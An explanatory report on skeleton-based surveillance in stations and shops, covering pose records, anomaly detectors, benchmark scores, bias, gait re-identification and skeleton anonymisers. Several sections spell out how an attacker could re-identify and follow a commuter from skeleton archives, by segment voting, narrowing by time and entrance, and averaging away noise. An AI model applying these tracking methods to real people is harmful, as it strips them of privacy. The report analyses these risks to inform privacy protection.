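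Many systems use the 17 points of COCO, a standard image collection: the nose, eyes and ears, and both shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Here is part of an invented record of the commuter, from camera 3 at 08:10:24, track number 417:

| Joint | Across (pixels) | Down (pixels) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 512 | 188 | 0.94 |
| Left shoulder | 538 | 236 | 0.97 |
| Left hip | 529 | 352 | 0.93 |
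| Left knee | 541 | 428 | 0.88 |
| Left ankle | 556 | 505 | 0.81 |
| Right ankle | 470 | 498 | 0.34 |

The right ankle has a low confidence because her suitcase is in front of it.

The full record has 17 × 3 = 51 numbers, or 204 bytes at four bytes each. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,080 by 720 pixels, the size that Yao and colleagues recorded, takes 2.3 million bytes, over 11,000 times as much. At 15 frames a second, the skeleton records for a one-minute crossing take up 184 kilobytes. A year with 250 such crossings produces about 46 megabytes, so storage costs give the operator no reason to delete the records.

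The skeleton leaves out the woman's face, skin, coat and suitcase, and the platform behind her. It keeps her proportions, and in this frame her thigh measures 77 pixels and her shin 78. It also keeps her posture and, over several frames, the way she moves, which may be enough to recognise her. The camera number and the time place her in the station.

A system that analyses skeletons may also store other descriptions of people. In *Understanding Policy and Technical Aspects of AI-Enabled Smart Video Surveillance*, Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2023) write that their system, built at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, also computes a feature map from each person's image to match people between cameras. That map can contain information about clothing, which the skeleton omits.

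### Blurring, silhouettes and body meshes

Vendors use "anonymised video" for several treatments that remove different things:

| Treatment | Still in the record | Gone |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring people | scene, objects, outline, rough colours | fine detail of face and clothes |
| Silhouettes | scene, objects, outline | face, skin, colours |
| Body mesh | build and posture, often within the scene | face, hair, clothes |
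| Skeleton | joint positions | outline, clothes, objects, scene |

A body mesh is a three-dimensional surface fitted to a person. In *Towards A Framework for Privacy-Preserving Pedestrian Analysis*, Kunchala, Bouroche and Schoen-Phelan use a model with 6,890 surface points, which software computes from ten numbers for body shape and the rotations of 23 joints. They erase the pedestrians from the video, fill the gaps with plausible background and draw the meshes in their place. Planners can still see how people behave around a crossing or a parked car. But the ten shape numbers are an estimate of each pedestrian's build, so a mesh describes the body more fully than a skeleton does.

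Blurred and blacked-out videos keep nearly everything except the people, which is enough for some incident detectors. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. In *Unmasking Performance Gaps*, Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2025) made versions of UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, with every person blurred or blacked out, and tested four detectors on them. The best detector scored 85.9% on the original videos, 85.6% with people blurred and 85.1% with people blacked out.

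Another of their detectors improved in AUROC from 83.6% to 84.5% when they blacked people out, but its false alarm rate rose from 48% to 99.7%. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks frames. An operator also has to choose the score that triggers the alarm, and a detector with a good AUROC can be useless at that score.

### How a detector learns normal movement

A station can't film enough real emergencies to train on, so most skeleton-based detectors learn from ordinary footage and flag whatever departs from it. *STEP* (Micorek, Koziński and Possegger, 2026) describes one of the most accurate current methods, which takes 12 consecutive frames of one person, about half a second. A pose estimator finds two coordinates for each of 18 joints in every frame, so each clip becomes a list of 18 × 2 × 12 = 432 numbers.

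The method first compresses this list by principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which the training clips differ from one another. The largest difference corresponds to walking across the picture, and the next to walking towards or away from the camera. STEP keeps 48 of these patterns and describes a clip x by how much of each it contains:

z = Λ^(−1/2) Wᵀ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average training clip, W holds the patterns, and Λ holds their variances, which put all 48 amounts on the same scale.

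A neural network f then learns an "energy" for each clip, equal to −log q(z) up to a constant, where q is the probability density of normal movement blurred by a little noise. Common movements have low energy and rare ones high energy. During training, the researchers add random noise of size σ to a normal clip z to get a distorted clip z′, and adjust the network until the slope of f at z′ matches

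(z′ − z) / σ²

This slope points away from the real clip, so the energy rises as a movement becomes less like the training footage. The method uses ten noise sizes, from slight to large.

The compression matters because adding noise directly to joint coordinates produces impossible bodies with stretched bones. When Micorek and colleagues applied an earlier method this way, its AUROC on the UBnormal benchmark fell from 80.7% with two-frame clips to 70.6% with 32-frame clips. STEP reached 90.4% with 12 frames.

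To score a new clip, the program compares its energy at each noise size with the training average, measured in standard deviations, and takes the largest result. It then multiplies that by c, the average confidence of the joints:

anomaly score = c × maxᵢ [ (f(z, σᵢ) − meanᵢ) / sdᵢ ]

Weighting by confidence, in both training and scoring, prevents many false alarms caused by bad tracking, and without it AUROC was only 84.0%. But it also lowers the score of a person in real trouble whom the camera captures poorly. Suppose the alarm threshold is 2 and the commuter's fall scores 3 standard deviations before weighting. A confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 2.7, which alerts staff. If a pillar hides her legs and confidence drops to 0.5, the score is 1.5 and staff get no alert.

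The software in *Motion Semantics Guided Normalizing Flow for Privacy-Preserving Video Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts movements into 512 basic units, then looks for unlikely sequences, such as lying down and immediately running, and for odd versions of ordinary movements. Its accuracy on real footage is close to STEP's.

### What the change costs

In 2023, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues reported that video analysis performed much worse with skeletons than with pixels. Anomaly detection on ShanghaiTech, footage from 13 university campus cameras, fell from 97.48% to 73.72% AUROC. Action recognition accuracy on NTU60, another standard test, fell from 96% to 83.07%.

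Both comparisons were uneven. The pixel-based anomaly detector was trained on videos labelled as containing incidents, while the skeleton-based one was trained only on normal footage. For action recognition, the same table in the paper lists another skeleton method at 92.76%, which would make the loss about 3 points instead of 13.

Later results put the two on a more equal footing. Song and Lee (2026), in *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection*, compile scores for many methods and add one of their own that uses neither pixels nor skeletons, only the changing position, size and shape of each bounding box. The table gives the best pixel result they list, STEP's result for skeletons, and their box method (AUROC, %):

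| Benchmark | Pixels | Skeletons | Boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech | 86.7 | 86.2 | 84.9 |
| UBnormal | 72.8 | 90.1 | 68.0 |
| MSAD, human-related | – | 74.1 | 69.7 |
| MSAD, all events | – | 53.8* | 57.2 |

*An older skeleton method, STG-NF.

On ShanghaiTech, the gap between pixel-based and skeleton-based methods has shrunk to half a point. The large lead on UBnormal is weaker evidence because its scenes are computer-generated, and because Micorek and colleagues used its labelled validation clips to choose their settings, which a station with no labelled incidents couldn't do.

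MSAD covers 55 kinds of abnormal event in varied places, and the score in the last row is not much better than guessing. Skeleton researchers often report only "human-related" scores. According to *Reliability-Aware Prototype Calibration for Frozen Pose-Flow Video Anomaly Detection* (2026), these versions of the benchmarks leave out events that can't be reliably explained from skeletons, such as those dominated by vehicles or fire. The scores are fair for comparing skeleton methods with one another, but they don't measure detection of events such as fires, which a station manager also needs to know about.

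On ShanghaiTech, boxes alone scored 84.9%, within 1.3 points of STEP, and adding skeletons raised the score to 88.6%. An operator who mainly wants to detect running and cycling could skip the skeletons, keep much less information about each person's body, and reduce processing time by 31 milliseconds per frame.

### Bags, falls, crowds and theft

Micorek and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles to detect an abandoned bag or an illegal exchange of goods if everyone's posture looks ordinary. They reject adding images back because that would undermine the privacy that skeletons provide. The Charlotte system runs a separate object detector on the video and stores only a label, so its app can report a bag left behind, but this works only for objects the developers anticipated.

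Skeletons are better suited to detecting falls, because a fall changes posture abruptly. Micorek and colleagues expect that if someone falls out of sight, the movement leading up to the fall will usually have raised the anomaly score already. This is plausible, but the accuracy score on UBnormal combines falls with running, fighting and dancing, so it doesn't show how many falls the method misses. A half-second clip is also too short to show that somebody has been lying on the floor for five minutes, so the operator would need to add a timer.

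Crowds make skeleton methods less reliable. When Song and Lee randomly removed 10% of the detections in each track on ShanghaiTech, the skeleton method STG-NF fell from 85.9% to 80.7%, while their box method lost 2.5 points. In one example they show, a person's legs are hidden and the skeleton method gives a low score to a real anomaly. The losses would probably be worse on a packed platform, where people hide one another for seconds at a time rather than at random.

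Theft is even harder to detect. Yao and colleagues collected almost 20 million frames of ordinary shopping from six cameras in a US shop. They tested detectors on 898 thefts acted out by researchers and 53 real ones that the shop's security team supplied from two years of recordings. The best detector scored 87.2% on the staged thefts but 63.2% on the real ones, which would make it a poor basis for stopping anyone. The researchers blame differences in cameras, layout and customers' behaviour. People pretending to steal may also move more conspicuously than thieves do, and a skeleton can't show whether the hand going into a pocket holds a phone or a packet of razor blades.

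Retraining on recent footage every half day or day improved most of the results, but it requires the shop to store customers' skeleton data for six or twelve hours at a time, even if it has no other use for the data.

These scores combine results for everyone, so they don't show how the detectors treat wheelchair users. The nearest evidence is discouraging. STEP gave a high anomaly score to a pedestrian who turned round and walked backwards, because it had learned that people walk forwards. Its main example of a successful detection is a cyclist in a pedestrian area, whose skeleton appears seated and moves along without taking steps. A wheelchair user's skeleton would look much the same. If the training footage contains few wheelchair users, the system will probably flag them repeatedly, and each flag adds a record that singles them out. Developers could check this cheaply by filming volunteers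 in wheelchairs and on crutches and counting the false alarms.

### Skeletons from the ceiling

Skeletons are hard to estimate from an overhead camera. Directly under a ceiling camera, a commuter's head and shoulders cover her hips, knees and feet, so the network has to estimate the positions of most of her joints from the small part of her body that is visible. *Mo2Cap2* (Xu, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem with a downward-facing camera on a baseball cap. When the wearer sat down with both legs out of view, the software produced a standing pose.

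Yu and colleagues tested pose estimation with fisheye ceiling cameras. Labelled images from this angle were scarce, so they generated 50,000 artificial ones for training and tested on 701 real frames from a laboratory apartment. They measured accuracy by average precision, which rises towards 100 as more estimated joints fall close to their true positions. In the easier recording, with three people, the pose-estimation model HRNet scored 81.8 when given each person's true bounding box. It scored 65.4 when a detector had to locate the people, so finding people from above caused much of the error.

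Accuracy also varied across the picture, which the average does not show. People near the edge of a fisheye image look much as they do from a wall camera, and HRNet handled them well even without the artificial images. It had the most trouble with people who were bending over or were near the centre. A narrow lens pointing straight down keeps faces out of the picture, but it therefore captures people from the angles that are hardest for the pose estimator.

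A second camera can help, because someone directly beneath one camera can appear at an angle in the other. *Large Area 3D Human Pose Detection Via Stereo Reconstruction in Panoramic Cameras* (Heindl, Pönitz and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that covers a 6 by 6 metre area with two fisheye cameras 3 m up. Software turns parts of the round images into ordinary upright views, finds the joints in each, and combines the results from both cameras into a three-dimensional skeleton. Wide overhead lenses can therefore be used to extract skeletons, but the angled view may include the person's face. Protecting faces then depends on deleting the images, because the cameras' position does little to hide them.

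For some purposes the operator doesn't need a skeleton. With an overhead depth sensor, a drop in the commuter's head height from 1.6 m to 0.3 m is good evidence of a fall. But the software has to be set up to detect it. Luna and colleagues' program removes anything below 1 m to exclude objects such as luggage, so it would also remove the fallen commuter.

### Skin colour, dress and bias

Advocates often say that skeletons reduce discrimination. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues call their system's outputs "race, gender, age, and ethnicity agnostic", and Rashvand, Noghre and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security*, say the approach addresses concerns about bias. Advocates have a good argument, since a detector that receives only joint positions can't learn to associate a hooded top or dark skin with trouble. Two people who move in the same way get the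 same score if the pose estimator places their joints equally well.

The second condition is the weak point, because the pose estimator works from pixels. A long robe hides the knees, and dark clothes or skin may stand out less against a badly lit wall. Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues base their claim on the system's design and give no error rates for different groups, so the claim remains an untested assumption.

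If joints are harder to find on some people, the harm depends on how the detector handles uncertainty. STEP multiplies the score by the confidence, so those people would trigger fewer alerts, including when they fall. A detector without that weighting might classify badly placed joints as strange movement and raise more false alarms about them. Some developers discard low-confidence poses before training. When Micorek and colleagues tried this with a cut-off of 0.4, accuracy on UBnormal fell by 4.5 points because the training data no longer covered the full range of normal movement. If most of the discarded poses came from people in long robes, the model would learn a pattern of normal walking that excludes theirs.

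Bias can also enter through the choice of incidents. Security staff supplied the 53 real thefts in the shop study, and Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that US shops catch thieves in only about 2% of cases. If guards watch some customers more closely than others, the recorded thefts will over-represent those customers, and a detector tuned on them may work best on the people guards already suspected.

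## Recognising a person from body proportions and movement

The joint positions that let software detect a fall also describe a person's build and walk. Decades before software could extract a skeleton from ordinary video, psychologists found that people can recognise one another from this kind of information. In 1973, Gunnar Johansson fixed small lights to the joints of people in dark clothes and filmed them so that only the lights showed. A still frame looked like scattered dots, but once the dots moved, viewers immediately saw someone walking.

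James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski used a similar technique in 1977 to test whether viewers could also identify the walker. They filmed six students who knew one another and asked members of the group to name the walker in each clip. The viewers were right 38% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They could not see faces, hair or clothing, but they knew that the walker was one of six friends.

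The dots gave viewers fixed cues, such as height, shoulder width and limb length, and dynamic ones, such as stride, timing and arm swing. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) divide the information in a skeleton the same way and note that both kinds help identify people. Fixed cues barely change in an adult, and one clear frame may be enough to measure them. Dynamic cues take a few steps to measure and vary more from day to day. But a camera can time a woman's steps even if it can't measure distances and so can't tell whether she is tall or just standing closer.

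### How far height narrows a crowd

Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 cm, and a sensor measures the commuter's height to within 1.5 cm either way. The share of people who fit the measurement is

share = Φ((h + 1.5 − μ) / 7) − Φ((h − 1.5 − μ) / 7)

where h is the measured height, μ is the average, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution lying below z standard deviations. If she is of average height, the result is 17%, or about one person in six. Among the 200 people leaving shortly after she arrives, 34 would fit. If she were 14 cm taller than average, only five would. Height therefore exposes unusually tall and short people much more than everyone else.

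More measurements narrow the crowd further. If each measurement were independent and left one person in six, two would cut the 200 people to six and three would leave one. Eight would single out an average person in a city of a million. Nixon, a gait researcher at the University of Southampton, gives a similar example in his lecture slides. He multiplies Southampton's population of 300,000 by the shares of people who fit seven descriptions, including being male (1/2), a northerner (1/40), six feet tall (1/10) and slim (1/5), and is left with one person.

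Multiplying the shares like this is valid only if the characteristics are independent, and body measurements aren't. Francis Galton raised this objection to the system Alphonse Bertillon used in the 1880s to identify prisoners for the Paris police by measuring their bodies. Galton pointed out that a tall man is also likely to have long arms and feet, so measuring those too adds less information than Bertillon supposed.

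The loss depends on ρ, the correlation between height and leg length. Among people of the same height, the spread of leg lengths is √(1 − ρ²) times the spread in the whole population, or 44% of it when ρ = 0.9. The commuter's leg length then separates her only from people whose legs are unusually long or short for their height, and those differences are small compared with the measurement error. The table assumes that she is average on every measurement, that each measurement's error is the same fraction of its spread as it is for height, and that every pair of measurements in the last column has a correlation of 0.9.

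| Measurements | People left of 200, independent | People left of 200, correlated |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34 | 34 |
| Two | 6 | 12 |
| Three | 1 | 5 |

Even the correlated measurements narrow 200 people down to five. Movement could help separate those five, because a person's arm swing probably depends less on height than leg length does.

With strict cut-offs, one bad measurement eliminates the right person. If each of eight measurements is within its margin 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the commuter passes all eight tests only 66% of the time. Recognition software avoids this by ranking everyone by overall similarity.

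### From joints to a gallery match

*Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification Based On Skeleton Dynamics* (Joseph and Peleg, 2025) describes a program that identifies people from skeletons alone. A pose estimator first finds 33 joints in each frame and gives each joint three coordinates and a confidence value. The program then cuts the sequence into overlapping segments of 50 frames. At 16 frames a second, each segment lasts about three seconds, long enough for a couple of steps.

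The program treats each segment as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Within a frame, the links follow the body, so the knee is linked to the hip and the ankle. Each joint is also linked to itself in the next frame. A neural network processes this graph in layers, and in each layer it mixes every joint's numbers with those of its neighbours:

f′ = W₀ f A₀ + W₁ f A₁ + W₂ f A₂

Here f holds the numbers for all the joints and f′ holds the new ones. Two of the three A tables list which joints are connected, one for each direction along the limbs, and the third links each joint to itself. The W tables hold weights that the network learns in training. Each layer then combines nine neighbouring time steps, which lets the network respond to movement as well as posture. Five layers turn the 50 frames into 256 numbers for each joint, and the program merges these across the body into one list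 of 256.

A second network does the same with bones, each described by the difference between the positions of two joints, which directly gives the limb's length and direction. The two networks' outputs together form a 512-number embedding of the segment. Joseph and Peleg train the networks with triplet loss, as developers do for colour images, and the gallery search works as it does for faces. Training took about an hour on one consumer graphics card, so cost would hardly deter an attacker who had suitable recordings.

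Other recognisers calculate the dynamic cues explicitly. Quan and Zhang (2026), in *Dual-stream spatiotemporal fusion with dynamic feature mapping for gait-based identity recognition*, compute 16 joint angles in each frame. For the knee, if a is the line from the knee to the hip and b the line from the knee to the ankle, the angle is

θ = arccos( (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) )

In the invented record of the commuter, her left hip, knee and ankle give 178°, an almost straight leg. The program gets the speed at which a joint bends from the frames before and after:

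ω = (θ_next − θ_previous) / (2Δt)

If her knee goes from 178° to 150° between those two frames, in video recorded at 15 frames a second, it is bending at 210° per second. Quan and Zhang also compute accelerations, and they divide bone lengths by height to add cues that stay fixed as a person moves. On CASIA-B, a laboratory collection, their simplest version recognised 80.8% of walks. Adding joint angles brought the largest single improvement, 4.5 points, and the full system reached 95.8%.

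### After a change of clothes

A skeleton omits clothing, so matching people by skeleton should still work when they change clothes. Joseph and Peleg tested this on CCVID, a video collection of 226 people with two to five outfits each. They trained their method on 75 people and searched for the others, removing any gallery recording in which the person wore the same clothes as in the query. The method ranked the right person first for 92.7% of queries, compared with less than 1% expected by chance. The best of the other methods they tested, which also uses faces, scored 90.5%.

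Much of this accuracy came from combining evidence. A plain search using a single segment reached only 54.8%, and voting across all the segments of a video raised this to 88.1%. The people in the gallery are ranked separately for each segment, and each person receives 1/r votes, where r is their rank. Suppose the commuter ranks first, third and second across three segments. She gets 1 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.83 votes. A lookalike ranked second, first and sixth gets 1.67, so the commuter wins although she ranked first for only one segment. The remaining improvement came from re-ranking, which favours matches where the query and the gallery recording are each among the nearest to the other.

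A camera that records the commuter for three seconds would therefore recognise her much less reliably than one that follows her along a corridor. In an archive, tracking numbers already group her skeletons into one long sequence, so an attacker could apply the voting step to the whole sequence.

Oddly, the method scored exactly 92.7% both with and without the same-clothes recordings in the gallery. Joseph and Peleg attribute this to the method ignoring appearance, but the two tests use different galleries, so the scores would normally differ somewhat even then. CCVID shows volunteers walking towards a camera, often in clear view. Until someone repeats the test, 92.7% is best treated as a promising result for good footage, and 54.8% as a more cautious guide to short clips.

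### Results from streets and shops

The most demanding public tests use GREW, filmed in public places, and Gait3D, filmed in a supermarket. *GaitSnippet* (2025) lists the usual test groups as 6,000 people for GREW and 1,000 for Gait3D, so a random guess would be right about 0.02% and 0.1% of the time. Most of the best methods analyse silhouettes. *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 81.2% accuracy on GREW and 78.3% on Gait3D, and *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 81.0% and 76.7%.

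Results from joints alone are more relevant to an operator who stores only skeletons. In *SkeletonGait* (2024), Chao Fan and colleagues drew each joint as a blurred dot and gave the pictures to a neural network that processes images.

| Test | People in the test | Silhouettes | Joints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-B (laboratory) | 50 | 95.5% | 95.8%* |
| GREW (public places) | 6,000 | 81.2% | about 77% |
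| Gait3D (supermarket) | 1,000 | 78.3% | about 38% |

*Normal walking only.

The silhouette figure for CASIA-B comes from *Watch Where You Move* (2025) and is an average over walks in normal clothes, with a bag and in a coat. The joints-only figure comes from Quan and Zhang.

On GREW, dropping the outline lowers accuracy by only a few points. On Gait3D it halves accuracy to 38%, perhaps because shelves and other shoppers hide more joints, but that is still about 380 times the chance rate. Skeletons also add information that outlines lack. *PSGait* (2025) describes a later version of Fan and colleagues' system that combined the two and passed 85% on GREW. *MHRGait* (2026), which represents a walk as the changing settings of a digital body model, also improved outline-based recognisers when combined with them. Its own network has 2.76 million parameters, so it could run on modest equipment.

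In a technology news article published on 8 July, *AI security cameras may soon recognize your walk*, Vargas (2026) reported on a new gait recognition system for identifying people whose faces are blurred, hidden or too small. The most likely source is Quan and Zhang's paper, which a journal had published online six days earlier, though only the subject and date link the two. Both researchers work at Anhui Police College in China and name tracking criminal suspects as a use.

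The paper's main results are 95.8% on CASIA-B and 83.7% on Gait3D. The second figure would be the highest Gait3D result in the table, but the test used 300 people instead of the usual 1,000. The paper describes this as the official split and gives the dataset's size as 1,300 people, when it has 4,000. The gallery is too small for the figure to be compared with the others, and the result doesn't establish that police cameras can now recognise five out of six pedestrians. The evidence that joint angles and speeds help to identify people is more reliable.

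### Linking two recordings without a gallery

All these tests search a gallery of known people. Carr and colleagues built an attack that predicts whether two skeleton recordings show the same person, without needing a gallery. One network turns each recording into an embedding, and a classifier compares the two embeddings. The developer trains the attack on pairs labelled "same" or "different" and can then apply it to people who were not in the training data.

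Someone with access to the station's archive could compare one skeleton sequence of the commuter with every other sequence. As with a watchlist, false matches add up. If the comparison wrongly matches 1% of strangers, a day with 10,000 passers-by produces about 100 false matches. But the attacker can narrow the search to the 300 people who come in by the north entrance around ten past eight, which leaves about three. Repeating the search on other days helps further, because the commuter will keep reappearing among the matches while the strangers will tend to change. A method that is mediocre at matching two sequences can therefore become quite a good way to follow someone with regular habits.

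The largest demonstration that movement identifies people comes from virtual reality. Vivek Nair and colleagues (2023) studied 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a game in which people slice oncoming blocks in time to music. The equipment tracks only the headset and two hand controllers. After training on about five minutes of movement per player, the software identified the right person 94% of the time from 100 seconds of play, and 73% of the time from ten seconds. Random guessing would be right less than 0.002% of the time.

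The study identified players from three tracked points, far fewer than the 17 joints in a typical skeleton record, so having few points doesn't make a record anonymous. The objection that gait galleries are too small to prove much also applies less here, because this gallery was larger than the population of many towns. The study is weaker evidence of how well a station camera would identify people. Headsets measure position precisely dozens of times a second, and the players were all doing the same energetic task. The commuter walks past a camera in a few seconds, and on cold days she has her hands in her pockets.

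### Distance, shoes and luggage

Street cameras measure joints much less accurately than laboratory equipment. In the invented record, the commuter's shin is 78 pixels long, and placing her ankle two pixels too low adds under 3% to its measured length. If she were four times as far away, her shin would cover about 20 pixels, and the same error would add 10%, more than enough to hide the differences between most people's proportions. Averaging over many frames reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as when a pose estimator repeatedly places the knee at the hem of a long coat. A leg that swings towards the camera also looks shorter than it is.

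Carr and colleagues use a cleaner source, NTU RGB+D 60, which contains three-dimensional joint positions from depth sensors. A classifier trained on unaltered skeletons identified the correct person out of 40 in 75.4% of test clips. Three cameras filmed each performance at the same time, and the researchers trained and tested on different camera views. The training data may therefore have included the same performances from another angle, which would make the task easier than recognising somebody on another day.

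*Enabling Passive Gait Identification in Realistic and Uncontrolled Environments* (Topham, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports recognising people from joint angles with up to 98.66% accuracy, but the test was small. It covered about 65 adults with healthy gaits, filmed indoors and outdoors on planned eight-metre walks. Changes in appearance mostly involved adding or removing a coat or jacket. No scene contained several people, as a station at rush hour normally would. *A survey on gait recognition against occlusion* notes that crowds and pillars can hide a walker's legs.

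Poor light and bulky clothes also reduce accuracy. On SUSTech1K, an outdoor dataset of 1,050 people, the best silhouette method in the 2025 diffusion study reached 38.6% accuracy at night, and the next best reached 27.3%. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 64.8% accuracy with changed clothing. Skeleton methods are less affected by clothing but still need an image clear enough to locate the joints.

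Shoes alter both kinds of cue. A 5 cm heel would put the commuter well outside a height margin of 1.5 cm and shorten her stride. The University of Adelaide's *Measuring healthcare and security one step at a time* (2024) describes a study, led by its researchers, of how more than 700 people walk. According to Scimex's *Walk this way*, the accuracy of the study's models ranged from 52% to 100%, depending partly on footwear, speed and body mass, and was at least 89% for models trained on people in their own shoes. The participants walked on pressure pads, which measure the force of each step, so the percentages don't apply to cameras, but they suggest that a change of shoes can greatly affect the accuracy of a recogniser that hasn't been trained to allow for it.

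Carrying a suitcase stops the commuter from swinging one arm, and a sprained ankle could change the timing of her steps for weeks. These changes make her harder to match with last month's recordings, but they may make her easier to pick out within a single morning, when she might be the only one limping among 200 people. Her limb lengths stay the same, and an attacker who expects luggage and injuries can give limb length more weight.

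An attacker can also combine gait with other features. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop biometric system that identifies people beyond the face* describes FarSight, a system that combines faces, gait and body shape in video from drones and elevated cameras. It can use gait to support a face match that would be too weak on its own.

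## Altering skeletons so that they identify people less

If the station sends its skeletons to an outside company that detects falls, the company needs to know that somebody has fallen, but not that it was the commuter. The station could alter each skeleton before sending it, so that the action stays readable but her build and walk are harder to recognise. Researchers call software that does this an anonymiser, although it does not make people fully anonymous.

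The main methods are to add random noise to the joints, to transfer the movement to another person's body, and to train a network to alter the skeleton so that a recogniser identifies people less accurately. Most of the experiments use the 40 people in NTU RGB+D 60, so a random guess is right 2.5% of the time.

### Random noise on the joints

The simplest anonymiser moves every joint by a random amount in every frame. The amounts usually follow a normal distribution, and its standard deviation, σ, sets the strength. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, added noise of this kind and gave the results to networks trained on clean skeletons:

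| Noise (σ) | Actions recognised | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.001 | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| 0.005 | 44.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 26.6% | 17.4% |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 8.4% |

By the time the noise had cut identification to about one clip in six, the action network was missing nearly three-quarters of the actions.

Noise also gives less protection as recordings get longer. If each joint moves by about 5 cm along each axis, the measured length of the commuter's shin in a single frame is off by about 7 cm (5 × √2). But her shin doesn't change length, so an attacker can average the measurements over the 900 frames of a one-minute crossing. This shrinks the random error to 7 / √900, or just over 2 mm. The noise also makes bones look slightly longer, but it does so for everyone and an attacker can correct for it.

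*Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024) reports that software still identified every virtual reality user from *Beat Saber*-style headset data after the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and over 90% of users when it was 5 metres. Cutting the frame rate from 30 to 10 frames per second made almost no difference to identification.

Hanisch, Todt and Strufe (2026) found in *Pantomime* that using one random offset for the whole recording works better than drawing a new one for each frame, at every strength they compared. Successive poses are nearly identical, so when the noise changes between them, most of the visible difference is noise, and an attacker can separate it from the movement. A constant offset avoids this problem but leaves the speed of every joint unchanged, and speed also helps to identify people.

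### Transferring the movement to another body

Animators use motion retargeting to make one character perform another's movements. Carr, Xu and Lu (2024), in *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization*, adapted it to hide identity. Their software has two encoders, networks that each compress a clip into an embedding. The first, M, captures the action, and the second, B, captures the body and personal style. A decoder, D, turns a pair of embeddings back into a moving skeleton. To protect the commuter's clip s, the software combines her action with the body of a stand-in, whose clip is d:

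protected clip = D( M(s), B(d) )

If the stand-in is a tall man, the fall-detection company sees a tall man stumble on the stairs.

But M can carry over some of the commuter's style along with her action. When the researchers used a basic version, DMR, to transfer a woman's gesture to a man's skeleton, the result looked like a man imitating her. Their own version, PMR, adds two classifiers during training. One predicts the person from M's embedding, the other predicts the action from B's, and the encoders learn to make both fail. The training clips come in sets where two people perform the same two actions in front of the same camera, so the software can compare its output with the second person's real performance.

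A recogniser identified the right person in 85% of the original clips, but in about 20% after DMR and 6–12% after PMR. *Privacy-Centric Deep Motion Retargeting for Anonymization of Skeleton-Based Motion Visualization* (Carr et al., 2025), the published version of this work, says that PMR "effectively prevents the attackers from identifying the initial user". But the recogniser in the 2024 tests was a fixed attacker, trained only on original skeletons. Later tests with an adaptive attacker were much less favourable.

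### Learning a correction

Moon and colleagues' anonymiser keeps the commuter's own skeleton but moves its joints, using a small network that computes a shift for each joint one frame at a time. During training, an identity classifier learns to identify people from the shifted skeletons, while the anonymiser learns to make that classifier's predictions uncertain. The anonymiser must also keep the skeleton close to the original and the action recognisable to a second classifier.

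They aim to make the classifier unsure because an attacker could reverse the answers of a sex classifier that was reliably wrong. This was a small problem in one of their own results. When they trained a version to hide sex, one classifier's accuracy fell to 42.2%, where guessing would give 50%, so reversing its answers would be right 57.8% of the time.

Against networks trained on unprotected skeletons, their best anonymiser cut identification from 81.0% to 4.2%, while action recognition fell only from 95.1% to 91.8%.

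MIRAGE, the anonymiser that Carr and colleagues developed, extends this method by also using the earlier frames of the clip. It can therefore respond to how the commuter walks as well as to her pose. For each frame it computes

output = input + β × correction

where the input is the position of 25 joints in three dimensions and β sets the strength. If her knee is 48 cm above the floor and the correction raises it by 12 cm, the output is 60 cm at β = 1 and 54 cm at β = 0.5. MIRAGE doesn't need a stand-in or any future frames, so it can run live, and it took about 8 milliseconds per frame on a server's graphics processor.

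The training sets two aims against each other. In simplified form, they are:

- The identity classifiers minimise the identity error.
- The anonymiser minimises the action error − α × the identity error + penalties.

The minus sign rewards the anonymiser when the identity classifiers do worse, and α sets how much this counts. The anonymiser is penalised for moving joints too far, changing their speeds, stretching bones or producing skeletons that another network can distinguish from real ones. The developers train the anonymiser and the opposing networks in turn, then keep only the anonymiser.

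MIRAGE makes large corrections, moving each joint by 21 cm on average and leg joints by about 25 cm. Carr and colleagues also trained a copy of Moon and colleagues' anonymiser, which moves joints by about 9 cm. MIRAGE's better protection may therefore come partly from moving joints further, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of using earlier frames.

### What an adaptive attacker recovers

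Carr and colleagues compared these methods using SGN, a network built to recognise actions that can also learn to recognise people if its training clips are labelled with names. In the table, "existing" models were trained on unaltered skeletons and "retrained" models on altered ones. All figures are percentages of test clips.

| Method | Actions, existing model | Actions, retrained model | People, fixed attacker | People, adaptive attacker |
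|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 89.1 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Random noise (5 cm) | 7.3 | – | 21.8 | – |
| DMR (retargeting) | 5.0 | 43.1 | 14.2 | 38.1 |
| PMR (retargeting) | 2.4 | 19.9 | 7.3 | 24.2 |
| DisentangledTMR (retargeting) | 75.8 | 55.4 | 22.1 | 12.2 |
| Moon and colleagues | 88.7 | 88.7 | 44.3 | 69.4 |
| MIRAGE | 37.0 | 83.9 | 10.4 | 43.4 |

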